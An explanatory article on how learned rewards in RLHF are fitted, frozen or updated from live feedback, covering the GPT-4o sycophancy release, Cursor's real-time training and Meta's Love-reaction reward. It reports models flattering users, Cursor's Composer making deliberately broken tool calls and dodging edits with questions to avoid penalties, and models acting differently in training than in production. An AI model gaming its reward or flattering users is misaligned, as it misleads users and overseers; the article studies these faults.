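# Updating or freezing a learned reward: annotator fatigue, feedback drift and minority preferences

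## How a reward is learned from human judgments, and what can change afterwards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters compare outputs in pairs, and a statistical model, called the reward model, learns to predict which of the two people will choose. The system being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The policy is now usually a language model. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the reward, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF among several kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Some of the others use written examples, or tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly handles style and the subtler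 preferences that are hard to quantify.

A reward model reflects the judgments that particular people made at a particular time. Those people may tire, change their minds or be replaced. A single score for everybody also averages over people who disagree. Developers can keep the reward model fixed until they have reviewed a replacement, refit it continually on new judgments, or model raters separately and combine their preferences by an explicit rule. All three options use the same basic mathematics, which starts with one person choosing between two outputs.

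### From a choice to a score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation from it. They also recorded how strongly they preferred it, but the team used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight, however strong the preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a faster method, in which labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at once. A full ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. With either method, as Lambert points out, the chosen output need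 only be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

To turn choices into scores, most projects use the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to Zermelo's work of 1929 on "playing strengths". Write r(A) for the score of output A on a given prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is then

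P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give even odds. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, and by Bai and colleagues' conversion, a gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points.

The coefficient β, or choice sharpness, measures how reliably a rater picks the output they value more. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. With a reward gap of 1, the rater has a 62% chance of picking the higher-reward output at β = 0.5, compared with 73% at β = 1. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of r, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. Developers therefore usually set β to 1 and drop it from the formula, which amounts to assuming that all raters are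 equally reliable at all times. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, suggests that approximating the rater's irrationality could make learning more efficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons, used a cruder correction by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under that assumption, no reward gap, however large, predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence.

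A reward model's scores have no natural zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any constant to all the scores on one prompt does not change any predicted choice. A score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another output's score on the same prompt. Two reward models fitted in different months can therefore give every output a different raw score but predict the same choices, so anyone tracking change over time has to compare the differences between scores on the same prompt.

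### What the pooled likelihood leaves out

The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen output, y⁻ for the rejected one and β set to 1, that means minimizing

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over every comparison in the dataset and x is the prompt. If the model gives the chosen output a lead of 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum; if the model has the order backwards by the same margin, it adds 1.31. Because one network scores all prompts and outputs, what it learns from one comparison carries over to text that no rater has seen.

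Pooling means fitting one reward to everyone's judgments without recording who gave them. The formula has no index for the rater, the date or the rater's condition, so very different situations can produce the same fitted reward. Suppose 73 of 100 judgments of the same pair favour A. The best-fitting gap is log(73/27), almost exactly 1. The gap is the same if all the raters share a mild preference for A, if 73 people would always choose A and 27 would always choose B, or if the first 50 judgments of the day all went to A and the last 50 were close to coin tosses.

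Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that pooling treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This assumption is why pooling disadvantages people with minority preferences. It also fits real datasets poorly. At one stage of the Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Crowdworkers and the company's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons they both judged, and Bai and colleagues add that the pool of workers changed over time. The likelihood also treats each pair as independent evidence, but pairs from one person's ranking are far from independent. When the InstructGPT team shuffled such pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

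### From a score to a policy

The last stage trains the policy to earn reward. Left to maximize reward alone, it would move towards whatever outputs the reward model happens to score highest, including outputs quite unlike anything a rater has judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy and π₀ the model it started from. E is an average over prompts and over outputs that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient λ, the KL penalty, sets the price of that movement. The problem has an exact solution:

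π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If the starting model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward output's share of the two rises from 50% to 52% at λ = 10 and to 73% at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. A large λ thus keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small λ lets minor differences in reward almost entirely determine which output the policy produces. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors in the reward model too small to notice can become large errors in the policy.

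In practice, Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and thought that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary. With a penalty that weak, how far the policy moves from its starting point depends heavily on when training stops. Stopping too late leads to overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher learned reward still means better output.

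Notation varies between papers, which causes confusion. The λ used here is β in the work of Rafailov and colleagues and 1/β in the survey by Halpern and colleagues. From here on, β always describes how raters choose, and λ how tightly training constrains the policy.

### From never refitted to refitted within hours

These equations don't specify how often to fit r. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing implementations as offline, meaning that developers collect comparisons once, from a fixed policy, and fit the reward model to that dataset. Here, a static reward model is one that developers leave unchanged while they train and use the policy, until a reviewed replacement is ready. Online recalibration means repeatedly refitting or correcting the reward as new judgments arrive. Many schedules are possible between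 never refitting the reward and changing it several times a day.

Refitting at each release suits the way companies buy data. By Lambert's account, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and early batches often go to waste while the two sides settle the instructions. Anthropic's 2022 project moved faster, refitting its reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, the team trained new models on the old and new comparisons together. The weekly updates added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 collected earlier, so more than four in five of the final set predated the updates. Because old judgments are never given less weight, a reward that is refitted often can still respond slowly to a change in what people want.

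The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues already updated the reward frequently. It ran policy training, human comparison and reward fitting side by side, so the reward changed while the policy was learning from it. They chose their learning algorithms partly for robustness to a changing reward. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. Large language models made such frequent updates expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites this expense as its reason for updating after a large batch of comparisons rather than after every pair.

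*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three schedules for learning a reward. The offline version fitted the reward model once. The periodic version started from scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, using all the data gathered so far. The online version adjusted the existing reward model after every batch of 64. All the choices came from a simulated rater, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, which has no fatigue or drift. In an experiment like this, updating can help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy's outputs, but there are no changes in people's judgments to track. Updating for either purpose is called "online", so evidence that it works for one is easily mistaken for evidence that it works for the other.

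A fast-changing policy does not imply a fast-changing reward model, or any reward model at all. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the awkward term Z(x), which is the same for both outputs. The policy can then be trained directly on the comparisons, as a classification problem, with no separate reward model. But the comparisons were a fixed dataset, so the method as presented is as static as any other.

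Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on its users' live reactions instead. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for the company's coding model, Composer. Cursor serves the current version to users, converts their reactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reported that rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The Composer team changes the rules that turn behaviour into reward when it finds a fault in them, but its account does not describe using a learned predictor of human choices to train Composer.

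Keeping a separate reward model matters for oversight as well as engineering. Developers can run a refitted reward model and its predecessor on the same outputs, see where the scores diverge, and reject the new one before any policy has trained on it. When a policy trains directly on live feedback, there is no reward model to compare, so developers have to check the policy itself. Performance may also differ. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model and saw some improvement over the offline version, but the results were not competitive with their online method that kept one. This finding also comes from simulated raters.

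### Four things that can move

After the first fit, the match between the reward model and people's preferences can loosen for several reasons.

As training proceeds, the policy produces text unlike the text that raters compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score it.

Raters can become fatigued, meaning that time or load on the task alters their judgments. They can also drift, gradually applying a stricter or looser standard, even when fully rested. In both cases the recorded choices shift even if what people want outside the rating task has not changed.

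The population can change in membership, as new kinds of users arrive and old ones leave, or in values, as the same people come to prefer something else.

The system changes people's preferences. Someone who uses an assistant every day may come to like the sort of answer it gives, and their later feedback then partly reflects the policy's earlier behaviour. Refitting the reward on that feedback can reinforce that behaviour.

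Developers can keep the outputs constant by showing raters the same pair at intervals, which is called an anchor comparison. Suppose raters chose A over B 73% of the time in January and 62% of the time in June. With choice sharpness β fixed at 1, the fitted reward gap has halved, from 1 to 0.5. Tired raters whose β had halved would produce the same drop even if the reward gap were still 1. The drop could also come from the same raters applying a new standard, a different set of raters, a change in public opinion, or users whom the system has persuaded to prefer B. Maximizing the pooled likelihood gives the same new reward in every case, but only some of these causes give a developer reason to adopt it.

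## The case for keeping the reward model fixed between reviewed releases

Raters' judgments can shift because the public has changed its mind or because the raters are tired, and a refitted reward model learns both kinds of shift. A developer who cannot yet tell which has happened can keep the reward model fixed. The developer still collects new judgments but stores them in a dataset until the next release, so people can examine them before any policy trains on them.

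OpenAI works roughly this way, though it has not presented the practice as a principle. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes how engineers test many small changes to training separately, combine them into one candidate model and evaluate that candidate before launch. In the year after May 2024, the company released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, or about one every ten weeks. The account documents reviewed releases, which most of the arguments for a fixed reward depend on, but it does not specify whether every reward signal stays frozen during a training run.

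### Versions, audits and tracing a fault

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once. They cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. A simple way to write the combination is

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …,

where each r is one signal and each w its weight. Keeping the reward fixed means keeping all the signals and all the weights fixed. The same answer to the same prompt then gets the same score in March and in June, so a higher average on the same prompts must come from a change in the policy. If the reward has changed too, the two averages are not even on the same scale.

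A stored reward also lets developers trace an odd behavior to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Some months later, staff found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They then compared the scores that each reward signal gave to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins and to outputs from the same training tasks that didn't. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI removed that signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

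A developer who changes the reward every few hours could run the same audit by saving every version, but would have to search through a long history in which nobody has looked closely at any one version. A five-hour cycle, like the one Cursor uses to update its coding model, produces about 1,750 versions a year, while ten-week releases produce five.

Researchers outside the company need stable versions even more, because they cannot see the history. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT across 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, found that the behavior of the same API endpoint (the address through which other programs call a model) completely reversed within two months. That finding concerns the deployed model, not its reward, but a published test of such a system can become outdated without anyone noticing. Dated versions avoid this problem. In October 2025, OpenAI published safety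 results that compared the August 15 version of its default model with the one it launched on October 3.

### Keeping feedback from moving the target overnight

Anyone whose ratings are used to fit the reward can shift it. Suppose 1,000 users compare A with B and split evenly, so the fitted reward gap is zero. A hundred coordinated votes for A raise the gap to log(600/500), or about 0.18. At λ = 0.1, that would lead a policy that started out indifferent to favor A by about 6 to 1. If the reward updates live, the campaigners can watch the effect and vote again. If the reward is fixed, their votes have no effect until the next release. This delay helps only if someone reviews the votes before then and so has a chance to notice that they all came from new accounts on one afternoon.

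Most users have no such plan. They approve of whatever pleases them at the moment, and this can move a reward just as far.

### Written rules as a check on the learned reward

A reward model is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters which behavior it rewards. But a developer can write down how the policy should behave and then test for it. OpenAI has written such a description, called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some of its rules are hard limits and others are defaults that users or developers can override. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change; they should not "quietly drift based on vibes". If training teaches the model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as "a serious bug" and changes either the behavior or the Spec.

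This is about as close as OpenAI comes to arguing for a fixed target. The target still changes, but through edits that people can see. Anyone at the company can propose a change, staff from several departments approve the final text, and OpenAI publishes new versions in a public repository.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec using 596 prompts that cover 225 of its clauses. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, so the highest-scoring model was also the grader. The test is coarse, with fewer than three prompts per clause on average and no trick questions. Some of the improvement over the older models is due to changes in the Spec after OpenAI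 trained them.

Tests like these examine the finished policy, after any fault in the reward model has already affected training. It seems possible to check earlier, by scoring sample answers with a candidate reward model before training anything on it. Guo and Wolfe wrote such answers to validate their grading instructions, and people labeled them compliant or noncompliant. If the candidate scores a noncompliant answer above a compliant one for the same prompt, the developer knows which clause it gets wrong. That result would remain valid as long as the reward model stayed fixed.

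Turning written values into a reward can also introduce errors. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. An automated judge turned values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, and the researchers trained a small language model against them. After 1,000 training steps, criteria that emphasized these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than criteria that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the figure in both directions. Still, a developer who writes "be supportive" and freezes the resulting reward may also freeze in a tendency to reward sycophancy.

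### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

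The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the company thinks this feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

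Freezing a single reward model is not enough to keep the reward fixed, because adding another signal changes the reward and can reduce the frozen model's influence. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. If thumbs have a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If they have half, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. At λ = 0.1, a policy that was initially equally likely to give either answer would favor the candid one by about 148 to 1 in the first case and the flattering one by about 12 to 1 in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.

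The candidate then went through review. Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company tracks their reactions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's deployment checks did not test for it. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

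Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but such tests miss faults that appear only in combination. Three changes can be on or off in eight ways, and ten changes in 1,024. This weakens the claim that a fixed release lets developers trace a regression to one change, which is easy only if the release contains few changes.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard for a different reason. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were much the same as what the new signal had trained the model to produce. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good. A release gate needs some evidence that was not also used in the reward, and in April 2025 that was mainly the testers' unease.

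Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a harsher account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B tests preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. If the Times reporters are right, people had identified the problem but lacked the authority to stop the launch, whereas the newsletter Interconnects had concluded that OpenAI lacked a measurement that showed the model was strange.

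OpenAI's new rules partly give them that authority. Before the incident, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI has since committed to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, on qualitative evidence if necessary and even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and explain known limitations even with minor updates.

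Because OpenAI had kept an earlier version, it could undo the release before it fully understood the fault. But the earlier version, GG, released in late March, had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in math, science and coding. When one release changes both capabilities and personality, a company cannot undo one change without losing the other.

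The incident is weak evidence against live updating, because OpenAI added a new signal to a periodic release, reviewed the result and launched it, rather than refitting the reward model on each day's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The review missed the fault, and the case for fixed releases relies on such reviews. Supporters of live feedback can fairly add that ordinary users exposed the fault within two days. Still, the fault arrived in one identifiable release, and OpenAI had an earlier version to restore. If it had been updating every five hours, it would have made nine or ten further updates in those two days, each trained partly on reactions to the previous ones.

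### How much of the blame belongs to user feedback

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change may have played a part. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement issued within days of the launch, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal but with everything else the same, which would come closest to showing whether that signal was responsible. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Thumbs ratings were probably not the only way users' preferences influenced the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices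 in millions of head-to-head comparisons.

Human feedback does not always favor flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three public collections of human comparisons for agreeableness. In the Anthropic data collected by Bai and colleagues, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on competing answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement that the user's claim deserved.

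The collections differ when agreeing with the user is a mistake. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are the group most similar to ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the result is consistent with OpenAI's suspicion. It does not confirm that suspicion, because the study did not examine ChatGPT's own feedback.

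Some sycophancy can occur without any change to the reward. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, with no retraining. The April update also changed how ChatGPT used memory, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and freezing the reward would not have prevented any such effect.

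OpenAI has not renounced user feedback since. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company "changed how we use feedback" and is working on measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, for GPT-5, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

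Once a developer trains a model against a sycophancy score, the developer's own later scores are a less independent check, so outside tests matter more. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites two such tests, one by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London and one by the nonprofit lab Transluce. In both, later GPT-5 models were safer with respect to sycophancy.

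The same system card also describes ChatGPT's router, which OpenAI does update continually. The router decides which model answers a request and learns from signals such as users switching models. OpenAI has not said in any of these documents whether thumbs data still enters the reward used to train the models themselves, or with what weight.

### What the first raters leave behind

The main objection to a fixed reward is that it preserves the mistakes and values of whoever supplied its data. A small group can dominate that data, as a few crowdworkers did for a time at Anthropic. If the group's members prefer confident wrong answers, every policy trained on their reward will tend to produce such answers. Auditors will be able to reproduce the reward, but versioning preserves its errors too. Stopping training early to avoid overoptimization would not help much either, because the error is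 in the reward from the start.

The reward model stays fixed only until the next release, when developers can recruit different raters, correct the instructions and train a new reward model. They can also revise the written rules then. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company adopted changes where they disagreed.

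If the reward model is released every ten weeks, a change in public preferences at a random time will come an average of five weeks before the next release, and collecting judgments and training add to the delay. This delay hardly matters for values that change over years, but it matters a great deal for how people want a model to discuss an election three weeks away.

Scheduled replacement does not answer the objection if developers train the new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, as Anthropic did in 2022, because the early raters' judgments can still outweigh those of later raters.

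Faults can also persist after the reward that caused them is removed. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to its source, and the habit reappeared in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing a model's own outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid these creatures. A developer who wants to replace a reward without carrying over its faults therefore needs new judgments from people outside the original pool, and a record of which old comparisons and model outputs remain in the new training data.

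## The case for updating the reward from a continuing stream of feedback

Users of an AI system constantly give new feedback on its output. They keep or delete a suggestion, put a heart on a reply, repeat a question more angrily, or leave. Supporters of live feedback want developers to train on these reactions as they arrive, so that the system follows what its users want now.

Part of the case for updating is that the feedback can come from users instead of paid annotators. Paid annotators usually follow the developer's guidelines, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators' judgments may not match everyday users' priorities. Users also know things that annotators can't, such as whether the code ran.

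No paid panel can match the volume of feedback from users either. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. If only one request in 10,000 produced a usable reaction, Cursor would collect 40,000 reactions a day, nearly twice the number of helpfulness comparisons from all of Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022.

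Individual reactions are noisy, but random mistakes largely cancel out when a reward model trains on many of them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, with one of the three labels picked at random. Tested on unanimous pairs, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%. More feedback does not, however, cancel out a bias that most users share.

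Developers who don't want to wait for users can simulate them, but this introduces errors. Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer that runs a coding model's commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) cites studies in which simulated users behaved quite differently from people on some tasks, and warns that small differences can grow over a conversation because each turn depends on the one before. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production.

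### From a reaction to the next model

Other live-feedback systems follow much the same cycle as Cursor's. They serve the current model, log what users do next, turn the log into a reward, train the policy on that reward, test the result and deploy it. They differ most in how they turn the log into a reward. A hand-written rule can assign points to each reaction, or a reward model can learn to predict reactions and then score outputs that nobody has reacted to.

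Cursor runs this cycle fast mainly because of the mathematics of the training step. Write J for the policy's average reward, R(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in situation s, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes that action. The direction in which to adjust the policy is

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)].

Training makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, and less likely if the reward was negative. The average E in the formula is over actions that the current policy took. Jain explains that after a single update, the logged actions come from the previous policy, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Cursor therefore deploys the new version and collects fresh reactions before the next step. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data raises the risk of overoptimization.

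Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot version, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from those of earlier versions. In an A/B test, the fresh prompts raised engagement depth (how much users who engaged did so) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged at all) by 1.6% compared with the old ones. The gain came from fresher prompts rather than fresher judgments, so a developer with a fixed reward model could have it too.

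### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. Its reward is a hand-written rule. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

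so the policy does best to stay silent whenever p is below 25%. The real rule also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which is still useful if each one interrupts somebody's work.

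Acceptance can also rise without live training. In *Building a Snowflake-Native SQL Autocomplete Model*, Snowflake, a data-platform company, reports using a language model as the judge that supplied the reward. Users' acceptance rate rose from 17.80% to 26.35%, a relative gain of 48%, even though the new model made 20% more suggestions. The two products had different baselines, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods.

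Cursor's agent, Composer, takes on larger tasks, editing files and running commands. In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without confidence intervals or the number of users, and does not specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Users may have complained less simply because the model responded faster.

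Composer also learned two ways of avoiding a bad score. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became the worse option. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if staff had not caught the problem through monitoring and changed the function.

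Tab's rule also gives zero for doing nothing, but its designers chose the point at which doing nothing scores better than acting, whereas Composer's safe option was unintended.

The clarifying questions also make the persistence figure hard to interpret. Suppose Composer gets 70 easy tasks, where 90% of its edits persist, and 30 hard ones, where 50% do. If it makes one edit per task, 78% persist overall. If it instead asks a question on half of the hard tasks, it makes 85 edits, of which 70.5 persist on average. The rate rises to 83%, even though the edits are no better. Cursor didn't publish an editing rate with its A/B results, so this effect could account for some of the 2.28%.

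Composer trains mainly in simulated coding environments, supplemented by users' live reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits the model's progress to scaling up training while keeping it close to real use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times more synthetic tasks than Composer 2 but doesn't mention live reactions, so outsiders can't tell how much they now contribute. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed it Grok Build in November.

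### Meta's Love reactions

In Meta's approach, user feedback reaches the policy through a learned reward model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues chose this signal because it is easy to interpret as approval and because people who give hearts tend to come back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations don't establish that earning more hearts would make users more likely to return.

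The reward model, P[Love], learned from a million replies, each labeled by whether it had received a heart. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts in this dataset to 10%. At the natural rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million replies. In pairs of later replies where only one had a heart, P[Love] scored that one higher about 85% of the time.

To test whether P[Love] could predict live behavior, the researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the Love rate in Meta's earlier A/B tests of those versions. With only ten versions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. But Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn Love reactions, so the result provides little evidence of how well the score predicts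 reactions once a policy has learned to raise it.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered about a million live prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Love reactions per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing |
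|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The Love rate rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, with 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta randomized users, who may each send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra Love reactions per million replies.

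Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but reward scores have no natural zero, so percentages of them mean little. The difference of 0.25 between the first and last versions is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size implies that annotators would choose the first version's answer over the last version's about 56% of the time.

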